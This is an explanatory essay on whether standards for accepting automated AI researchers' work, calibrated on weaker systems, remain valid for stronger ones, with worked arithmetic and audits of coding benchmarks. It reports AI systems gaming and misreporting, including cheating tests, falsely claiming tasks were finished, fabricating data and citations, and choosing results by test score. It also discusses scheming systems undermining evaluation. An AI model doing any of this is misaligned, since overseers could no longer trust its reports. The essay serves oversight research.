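# Whether acceptance standards tuned on weaker AI researchers stay valid for stronger ones

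## AI researchers and the standards by which their work is accepted

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI systems now do parts of this research themselves, including writing the code for experiments, running them, looking for misbehaviour in other models and writing up the results. An automated researcher is a system that proposes, runs and writes up research with little human help. Somebody has to decide whether to believe and build on its claims, for instance that a training method makes a model more honest.

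People use the mistakes of current AI systems to tune the rules for accepting automated researchers' work. Later systems will be stronger and may make different mistakes, and it is an open question whether the old rules will still separate good work from bad. The answer matters because a leading plan for making very advanced AI safe relies on automated researchers to do much of the work.

### How far automated researchers had come by late 2026

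In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, and expects that such a system could also do safety and alignment research.

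According to the figures behind the announcement, OpenAI's agents did a lot of work under human supervision. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human effort, whereas before June the human total had been larger. But high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks counted as successes, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The success rates therefore already depend on an acceptance standard applied by an AI system.

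Eleven days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported one of them in its headline. The 26 percent is the share for August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

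In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, followed with an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took 11 weeks. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It also found that people still controlled the research and used AI largely as an assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Productivity and the pace of progress are different quantities, but the gap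 between 12 and 1.9 is a reason to treat self-reports with caution.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

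So these companies did not yet have a fully independent AI researcher in late 2026, but the systems had gone further on narrower jobs. In April, nine Claude agents ran an alignment project in which they proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reproducing published research was also no longer much of a challenge. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results by rerunning its code on its data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

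The bottleneck has begun to shift from doing the work to checking it. The Next Web reported that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

### What an acceptance standard is, and how people calibrate one

An acceptance standard is the rule, test or review procedure people use to accept or reject a piece of research. It can be entirely mechanical. For example, if an automated researcher rewrites a program for training models, the developers might run a fixed set of automatic checks, called a test suite, on the new version and accept it if every check passes.

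A referee's checklist relies more on human judgment. The referee reads the paper and asks whether the experiment had a proper comparison group, whether the researcher chose the analysis before seeing the results, and whether the data support the conclusions. The paper passes if the answers are good enough.

A third kind of standard is a minimum score on a held-out test that the researcher neither sees nor optimises against. If an automated researcher submits a detector for deceptive answers, reviewers might run it on a thousand withheld conversations and accept it if it classifies at least 95 percent correctly.

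Calibrating a standard means setting it, and estimating how often it errs, using work whose correctness people already know. In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory calibrates the checklist on 300 papers written by its current AI systems. Experts first establish the ground truth, the correct verdict on each paper, by rerunning the experiments without using the checklist. They find that 100 papers have a serious flaw and 200 are sound. Referees who don't know these verdicts then apply the checklist. They pass 10 of the 100 flawed papers, a miss rate of 10 percent, and reject 30 of the 200 sound ones, a false-rejection rate of 15 percent. If the miss rate is too high, the laboratory looks at the flaws that got through, adds questions aimed at them, and measures again on fresh papers.

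The resulting number measures those papers and, indirectly, the AI systems that wrote them. A standard is valid for later work if passing it still means what it meant when the laboratory took the measurement.

### The plan in which each generation assesses the next

The argument for automating alignment research is that people may not have time to study each new AI system as long as they would like before building its successor. If they did, outdated acceptance standards would be a small worry. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the second, safe access to capable AI speeds up the work of handling it safely. If fast AI labour drives development while safety work depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time.

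Carlsmith therefore wants to aim first for AI that safely performs alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence without AI help could also build the MVP and then use its help for the rest. People could stay in the field, evaluating the work and intervening when they found a problem.

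*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes one version of the plan. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, join human researchers in developing alignment techniques for its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

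People delegate more of the research in each round. Early on, they choose the targets and assemble the safety assessment themselves from what the agents deliver. Later, the agents invent the metrics and assemble the assessments, and people act more like a funding body evaluating the results of its grants. The chain has to start with an agent that is not scheming, and each step in capability has to be small enough for Agent N to be able to align Agent N+1.

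In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues also require that, if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. This condition concerns acceptance standards, because when Agent N+1 delivers its first results, the only standards with known error rates will be those that people calibrated on Agent N and earlier systems. Reviewers can use these standards and hope they still hold, or wait until somebody has gathered new work with known verdicts, which uses up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

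### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

The risk of reusing a standard depends partly on the kind of work being judged. Bowkis and colleagues, again following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer, as they do about what a paper's findings imply.

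Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, and argues that many of these are in alignment research. Developers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm to see what happens. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as answers on honesty tests, the behaviour of weaker models or signals inside the network, and must judge what these show about the powerful model.

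Combining the evidence is also a fuzzy task. Ten papers may each suggest that Agent N+1 is safe, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how such agents behave, together they give much less reassurance than ten independent findings would.

Even crisp tasks involve some fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. The three standards described above have the same problem. A test suite shows whether code passes its tests, but not whether those tests are adequate. A checklist breaks a fuzzy judgement into smaller questions, some of which are also fuzzy. The 95 percent threshold is precise, but someone still has to judge whether the thousand conversations resemble the situations in which deception would matter.

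### Judging the work and judging the process behind it

Reviewers can consider more than the finished work. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system and how its developers made it. Most real evaluation combines the two, and he expects the same for automated alignment research.

The simplest way to judge an output is for a person to examine it. People can also use AI to help them, which researchers call scalable oversight. Carlsmith is unsure of the limits of this approach, but he finds it hard to imagine it enabling average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

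To judge the process, researchers start with tasks whose outputs people can check well. They study how a system behaves on those tasks and try to predict how it will behave where checking is weak. They can also look inside the system for evidence about how it works. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour can be extremely powerful even without much of this internal evidence, as long as the system is not scheming. A scheming system might interfere with the evidence on purpose.

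Reviewers can apply the same checklist to papers from a new generation of AI researchers, but a record of sound behaviour describes only the system that earned it. People have to decide how far to extend their trust in that system to a successor with different training.

### Two opposed expectations

Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors even from AI that makes no attempt at sabotage. They set aside scheming researchers, and also the case in which the search for an alignment method fails and everyone knows it. What concerns them is research that looks convincing and contains systematic errors that nobody has caught, so that developers deploy a misaligned system in the belief that it is safe. Human research has errors too, of course. The paper gives these reasons for expecting the errors of AI researchers to be harder to find:

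- Training on human approval favours work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones that judges miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people rarely make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under examination that it is facing a test of scheming.
- Agents share weights, data and training processes, which ties their results together more closely than those of human researchers.
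- The volume of research puts reviewers under pressure to hurry, and a larger body of evidence has more room for hidden connections.
- Solutions for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

They cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks as signs of trouble in existing systems. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. They grant that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. The figures therefore support the claim that AI systems produce misleading work, but the claim that this work will get past reviewers rests on the reasons in the list.

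Science has always contained mistakes and has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until later experiments and theory forced physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects bad judgement in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, but argue that alignment lacks safe opportunities for such correction, because an over-optimistic assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the mistake.

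Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He is optimistic about research that people can check through experiments, formal methods or both. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", where he also puts mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its new predictions come true or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, they mostly have to rely on thinking it through, and these fields have a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress.

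He thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He would automate that part first, then have the resulting AI researchers work on evaluation methods, including scalable oversight and the study of how AI behaviour carries over from one task to another. Better methods would then help with the conceptual part. Wen, Leike and co-authors, who ran the experiment with the nine Claude agents, also think AI can already take over research with measurable outcomes, under checks people can carry out, and that this research can help with the rest.

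Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that other fields face similar evaluation problems. These problems slow the automation of capabilities research too, and companies that want to automate valuable work have a strong incentive to solve them. But he cautions that solutions could arrive too late and that alignment may be harder to evaluate than other sciences. He calls failure "unfortunately plausible", whether from poor evaluation, scheming, or a lack of time and resources.

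Both sides regard work that nobody can test or formally verify as the hard part. They differ more over ordinary empirical research on alignment. Carlsmith emphasises that an experiment can show that the researcher was wrong, while Bowkis and colleagues emphasise the judgement calls involved in designing the experiment and deciding what its result means for a more capable model. If the conclusion depends mostly on the experiment's result, a standard tied to that result has a fair chance of remaining valid, since a prediction can fail no matter how able the researcher is. If it depends mostly on the judgement calls, stronger AI researchers could meet the same standard with accurately reported experiments and conclusions about safety that don't follow from them.

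## What calibration guarantees, and when the guarantee lapses

### From a miss rate to the share of accepted work that is flawed

A laboratory that knows its miss rate still doesn't know how much of the work it accepts is wrong, because that also depends on how much of the submitted work is flawed. In the invented calibration on 300 papers, referees passed 10 of the 100 flawed papers and 170 of the 200 sound ones, so 5.6 percent of the 180 papers they accepted had a serious flaw. If the same referees got 300 papers of which 250 were flawed, then at the same error rates they would accept 25 flawed papers and about 43 sound ones, and 37 percent of the accepted papers would be flawed.

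The calculation is easier with odds. In the original batch there were 100 flawed papers to 200 sound ones, so the odds of a flaw were 0.5. The referees let through a tenth of the flawed papers and 85 percent of the sound ones, which gives:

odds of a flaw after acceptance = odds before review × miss rate ÷ pass rate of sound work

Here the odds are 0.5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.059, which means 10 flawed papers for every 170 sound ones. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the share of papers that are flawed.

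To interpret a test result, doctors multiply the pre-test odds that a patient has the disease by a "likelihood ratio" calculated from the test's error rates (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same arithmetic to science, with statistical significance as the acceptance standard. In one example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. The test detects 60 percent of real links and passes 5 percent of false ones. A significant result makes a link about 12 times as likely to be real, but that only raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. Nearly every link the team accepts is therefore false, even though the test rejects 95 percent of false links.

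The odds that a result is correct, before anyone reviews it, depend on the question as well as on the researcher. If a laboratory gives a stronger automated researcher more speculative questions, its work may be wrong as often as the weaker researcher's was.

If the calibration papers are a random sample of what the researcher produces, the laboratory can use them to estimate the odds of a flaw in addition to the error rates. These estimates all have sampling error. Ten misses in 100 flawed papers are compatible with a true miss rate from about 5 to 18 percent. A larger sample of the old researcher's papers would narrow that range, but it would not show whether the estimates hold for a new researcher.

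Suppose sound work from a stronger researcher passes review as often as sound work did before. To keep the share of accepted work that is flawed from rising, the odds of a flaw before review must fall by at least the factor by which the miss rate rises. If the miss rate doubles, the odds must at least halve. The required fall is limited because the miss rate can't exceed 100 percent. If the old miss rate was 10 percent, a tenfold fall in the odds is enough even if reviewers no longer catch any flaws.

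### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

In a second example, again with invented numbers, reviewers pass 90 percent of sound papers. They miss 2 percent of crude errors, such as a mislabelled column, and 50 percent of subtle ones, such as a comparison that rules out the wrong explanation. The weaker researcher is wrong 60 percent of the time, and five in six of its errors are crude. The stronger one is wrong 30 percent of the time, but only one in ten of its errors is crude.

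| Per 1,000 papers | Weaker researcher | Stronger researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a crude error | 500 | 30 |
| Papers with a subtle error | 100 | 270 |
| Flawed papers accepted | 60 | about 136 |
| Sound papers accepted | 360 | 630 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 45.2% |
| Share of accepted papers that are flawed | 14.3% | 17.7% |

The stronger researcher makes half as many errors, yet its accepted work is less reliable because most of those errors are subtle. Reviewers still catch 98 percent of crude errors and half of subtle ones, so their overall miss rate rose by a factor of about 4.5. That outweighs the fall in the odds of a flaw before review, which dropped by a factor of 3.5, from 1.5 to 0.43.

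The miss rate could have risen to at most 35 percent without the old standard doing worse than before. It reaches 35 percent when about 31 percent of the stronger researcher's errors are still crude. If the share of crude errors is higher, the old standard does better than before. For example, if half the errors were crude, 11 percent of accepted papers would be flawed.

The jump in the miss rate from 10 to 45 percent does not by itself show that the standard is doing worse, because the miss rate also rises when a researcher stops making the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the stronger researcher made no crude errors and the same 100 subtle ones per 1,000 papers as its predecessor. The miss rate would be 50 percent, higher than in the table, but only 5.8 percent of accepted papers would be flawed. In the example, the standard does worse because the number of subtle errors rises from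 100 to 270. With 300 flawed papers per 1,000, that number has to pass about 206 before the standard does worse than it used to.

That could happen if work that used to fail visibly now fails subtly, or if the stronger researcher takes on problems where subtle errors are more common. We would need empirical evidence, beyond the formula, to know whether real errors change this way.

When a test's error rates change with the mix of cases, medical researchers call it the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test catches 97 percent of infections and correctly clears 97 percent of uninfected patients. In a study of the general population, where many cases are less clear-cut, the figures are 72 and 92 percent.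 For a family doctor whose patients have a 10 percent chance of infection, the hospital figures imply that a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection, while the general-population figures imply a 50 percent chance.

The equivalent mistake in research review is to calibrate on flagrant errors, which experts most easily agree are errors, and then apply the measured miss rate to everything.

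The measured accuracy of real tests also varies with the patients studied. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured diagnostic accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. But Usher-Smith and colleagues report a review of 23 meta-analyses in which only about a third showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how well a test for it performed.

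They also simulate a disease with no sharp boundary, such as high blood pressure. When the whole population gets healthier, a larger share of the remaining cases lies close to the cut-off, so the test misses a larger share of them. Research quality could work the same way, with no sharp line between crude and subtle errors. In the simplest version of this model, every paper improves by the same amount and reviewers' measurement error stays the same. Reviewers then miss a larger share of flawed papers, but the share of flawed work among accepted papers still falls. An old standard is therefore fairly safe when improvement is uniform. It becomes risky when improvement removes the errors reviewers can see but leaves or adds errors they can't.

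### What people can see without ground truth

How often the work is wrong, the mix of errors, and the miss rate for each kind of error can all change from one generation of researchers to the next. The miss rates stayed fixed in the table, but they could rise, for instance if a stronger researcher wrote up a subtle error so fluently that reviewers stopped looking for it.

Reviewers may also behave differently as errors get rarer. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Just making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent in experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets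 from other items showed no reliable change. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was larger when they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

This is only an analogy for research review. Most of the experiments made targets far rarer than the errors in the table, and the meta-analysis has signs of publication bias. Reading a paper is also closer to sorting cases into categories than to searching a picture, and in some categorisation tasks the effect reverses, with people who get no feedback starting to count milder cases as targets. Still, the analogy is a reason not to assume that reviewers will keep catching half of all subtle errors after the researcher has improved.

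A laboratory can see the acceptance rate before anyone has established the correct verdicts on the new papers. In the example, that rate rises from 42 percent to 76.6 percent, which is what people would hope to see from a better researcher.

To get from there to an error rate, the laboratory has to assume that something has stayed the same. Statisticians often use an assumption called label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates it with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray, so the program's error rates for sick and healthy patients stay the same. Someone who knows these rates can calculate the share of patients who are ill from the share of positive results.

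In the example, label shift would mean that flawed papers are less common but otherwise look the same as before. The laboratory therefore assumes that reviewers still pass 10 percent of flawed papers and 90 percent of sound ones. Under that assumption, an acceptance rate of 76.6 percent implies that 16.8 percent of all papers are flawed, but only 2.2 percent of accepted ones. The true figures are 30 percent and 17.7 percent. The method is valid under label shift, but that assumption is false here, so the laboratory underestimates the share of accepted papers that are flawed by a factor of eight.

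The laboratory can do better if reviewers record why they reject each paper. It can then count crude and subtle errors separately and see changes in how common each kind is. Reviewers catch about 29 crude errors and 135 subtle ones per 1,000 of the stronger researcher's papers. If they still catch 98 percent of crude errors and half of the subtle ones, the laboratory can infer that there were about 30 crude errors and 270 subtle ones. It also has to allow for errors that reviewers wrongly allege in sound papers, but calibration can measure how often this happens. The laboratory can therefore, in principle, detect a change in the error mix without ground truth, provided the miss rate for each kind of error has held steady.

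The method fails if that miss rate has changed. If reviewers now miss 80 percent of subtle errors, they would catch 54 of the 270, and the laboratory would estimate the total at around 100. The acceptance rate would rise to about 85 percent, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether reviewers were missing more errors or the researcher was making fewer. Lipton and colleagues also require every category in the new data to have appeared in the old data, so the method can't handle a kind of error that nobody saw during calibration.

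Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew all the old data, including the correct answers, and everything about the new data except the answers couldn't work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data without further assumptions. This is because the link between what an item looks like and its correct answer may have changed in any way. Statisticians usually call a change in that link concept shift. Under concept shift, two papers that look identical to reviewers can have different chances of being flawed, depending on which researcher wrote them. Label shift also changes those chances, but by an amount that people can calculate.

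The proof rules out a method that works for every possible change, but some methods may still work in practice. Garg and colleagues also tested one that uses a model's confidence in its own answers. They choose a confidence threshold so that, on old data with known answers, the share of items below it equals the model's error rate. They then use the share of new items below that threshold as their estimate of the new error rate. Across several collections of images and text, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

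A laboratory could try something similar with its reviewers' confidence. The estimate would be good if reviewers were less confident about papers with subtle errors, including those they accepted. The estimate would not reflect flaws that leave reviewers fully confident.

Psychologists face the same problem when they give one test to different groups, and they call the property they want measurement invariance. According to *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, a test should show differences between people only if they differ in the attribute it measures. Otherwise, each group may need its own norms. A strong version, scalar invariance, requires people with the same level of the underlying trait to get equivalent scores whatever their group, according to *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire across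 socioeconomic status*.

For research review, the groups are generations of automated researchers. A standard is invariant if equally good papers have the same chance of passing no matter which generation wrote them. In the table, this holds for each kind of error, since a subtle error has a 50 percent chance of getting through whoever made it. It doesn't hold for flawed papers as a whole, since a flawed paper has a 10 percent chance of passing if the weaker researcher wrote it and a 45 percent chance if the stronger one did. So a laboratory that reports its miss rate separately for each kind of error may be able to reuse those rates for the next generation, while its overall miss rate depends on the old generation's mix of errors.

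Psychologists usually test for invariance by checking whether a questionnaire's items relate to one another in the same way in each group, as *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* describes. A laboratory could do the same with a referee's checklist. For example, if older papers that lacked comparison groups also tended to overstate their conclusions, and newer papers don't show this pattern, the checklist may be measuring something different in the newer papers. The test needs no ground truth, but it would miss an error that no item on the list catches.

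### When most rejections are mistakes

A standard can also lapse in the opposite direction, when most of the papers rejected under it are sound. In the example, reviewers reject 10 percent of sound papers in both generations. Per 1,000 papers submitted, only 7 percent of the weaker researcher's rejected papers are sound (40 of 580), compared with 30 percent of the stronger researcher's (70 of about 234). A rejection is therefore much weaker evidence that something is wrong with the stronger researcher's paper, even though the false-rejection rate is the same.

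Broken automatic tests account for a larger share of failures as solvers improve. Suppose 10 percent of the tests in a set are broken and reject every solution, including correct ones. A solver that is right 30 percent of the time on the sound tests fails 730 of 1,000 tests, and the broken tests account for 100 of these failures, about 14 percent. A solver that is right 90 percent of the time on the sound tests fails 190, and the same 100 broken tests account for about 53 percent of them. This stronger solver scores 81 percent, and a perfect solver would score only 90 percent.

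Developers who keep treating failures as the model's mistakes will then spend much of their effort on problems the model doesn't have. If they pick or train models by the score, they will also favour whatever behaviour passes a broken test, which may have little to do with doing the task well.

False rejections can also raise the share of flawed papers in the accepted work, because the formula divides by the pass rate of sound work. A stronger researcher might solve problems in unfamiliar ways that a checklist written for the usual methods doesn't allow for. If only 70 percent of its sound papers passed instead of 90, the flawed share of its accepted work would rise from 17.7 to about 22 percent, even if it made the same errors and reviewers caught just as many of them.

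### Two coding benchmarks

This has happened to a widely used standard for judging AI programmers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and asks it to fix the code. The fix must pass a set of tests that the model can't see. Some of those tests were known to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

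Over six months, the best score on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified rose slowly from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently when it made 64 attempts at each of the 500. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked any fault they reported.

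They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the solution that the task description did not mention. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never named, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

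That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, at a time when the best model was failing 19.1 percent. The faulty problems and the failed ones only partly overlap, so the faults explain fewer of the failures than you might expect from the similar percentages. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the task didn't ask for. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. The standard was therefore rejecting correct fixes and also rewarding models for having seen the answers.

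The three engineers who reviewed each problem in 2024 had missed these faults or let them pass. The faults would have mattered less then, because weaker models had so many genuine failures that a few unfair ones made little difference to the score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent review identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineer review identified 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates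 that about 30 percent are broken overall.

Some of the faults were trivial. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space while its hidden test required two.

But a model can still pass some of the broken tasks. One that scores 80.3 percent fails only about 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' route identified as broken. One reason is that some broken tests barely check the feature the task asks for, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

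An outsider had reported lax tests months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. Its author used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests predated a bug fix in the project, so only a wrong answer could pass.

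That audit and the one of SWE-bench Verified differ partly because the auditors looked in different places. OpenAI started from problems that a strong model kept failing, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. It rarely reveals tests that accept bad work, because those tests produce passes. Finding them requires rechecking work that the standard has already accepted, as the auditors did with the random sample.

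## How the mistakes change as AI researchers get stronger

Whether an old standard still works for a stronger researcher depends on which errors disappear and which remain. AI systems have produced complete research papers since 2024, and people have checked some of their papers, programs and proofs closely enough to see how the errors differ between systems.

### What early systems got wrong

In autumn 2024 Sakana.ai, a Tokyo start-up, announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to handle the whole research process, from coming up with an idea to reviewing the finished paper. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave it a project on cutting the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They ran it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and supplied working code and two initial ideas. The system added ten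 more.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran, because the system couldn't fix its own coding errors. It wrote papers on the other seven, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. In one, it claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up. The system also labeled all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique.

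One of the papers was about cross-validation, in which a researcher tests a model several times, each time holding back a different part of the data. The plan was to try a lower-energy version with two, three, four and five parts, but the code used two every time, and the system didn't rerun the ordinary version for comparison. The results made the lower-energy version look more accurate than the ordinary one. Beel and colleagues point out that this is impossible by design, because the lower-energy version can save energy but can't improve accuracy.

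The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including at least four that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejection of the seven is little evidence that it can recognize bad work.

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, a programming agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning projects. In eight of them, it reported results that came from made-up or placeholder data. The logs showed that when a program crashed or software was missing, the agent often generated plausible numbers and carried on, even under explicit instructions not to fabricate results.

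Human reviewers, who worked mostly from the papers, caught some of these cases because the values made no sense. In one paper, random guessing scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. AI judges that could also read the code and logs caught more. The writing was already far better than the research. The judges gave complete papers by three models average scores of 7.4 to 7.75 out of 10 for clarity but 3.35 to 4.05 for soundness. Chen and colleagues' research agent also cited nonexistent papers in half of its tasks.

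Other errors can't be detected from the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such errors in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it couldn't have appeared in the systems' training data.

The experimenters flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random to find out whether the systems peeked at the test data. A program that has learned the true rule can then score only about 80 or 70 percent, so a higher score would show that the system had peeked. Neither system did, but both chose which experiments to report using a score that included the test results, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test even if those experiments had done badly in training or validation. This inflates the reported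 result, much as training on the test data would. Both systems also sometimes made up a dataset, or used only part of the one they had, without mentioning it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such faults. It was right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74 percent when also given the logs and code.

Most of the errors in these three evaluations have a routine check that exposes them:

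| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| The experiment failed, or the numbers are invented | Rerun the code and compare its output with the paper |
| The code doesn't do what the paper describes | Read the code against the plan |
| A cited paper doesn't exist | Look it up |
| A known idea appears as new | Ask someone who knows the field, or search for it |
| The dataset changed without notice | Compare the data used with the data supplied |
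| The researcher picked results by their test scores | Read the logs of all the experiments, then repeat the test on new data |

Reviewers don't need to be smarter than the researcher to run these checks, but they need its code, data and logs. A laboratory that calibrated its standard on papers like these would learn to run the checks and would probably measure a low miss rate. But it would learn little about the errors that remain when the code runs, the numbers are real and the references exist.

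### Five models and one set of tests

These systems differ in too many ways to show a trend. Software offers a cleaner comparison. In a March 2026 study, researchers took attempts by five models at problems from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real problem reports described above. From oldest to newest, the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). All five faced the same hidden tests.

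The researchers asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 of the models' changes to three projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, and would have accepted only 68 percent of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent.

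After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the tests' pass rate (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

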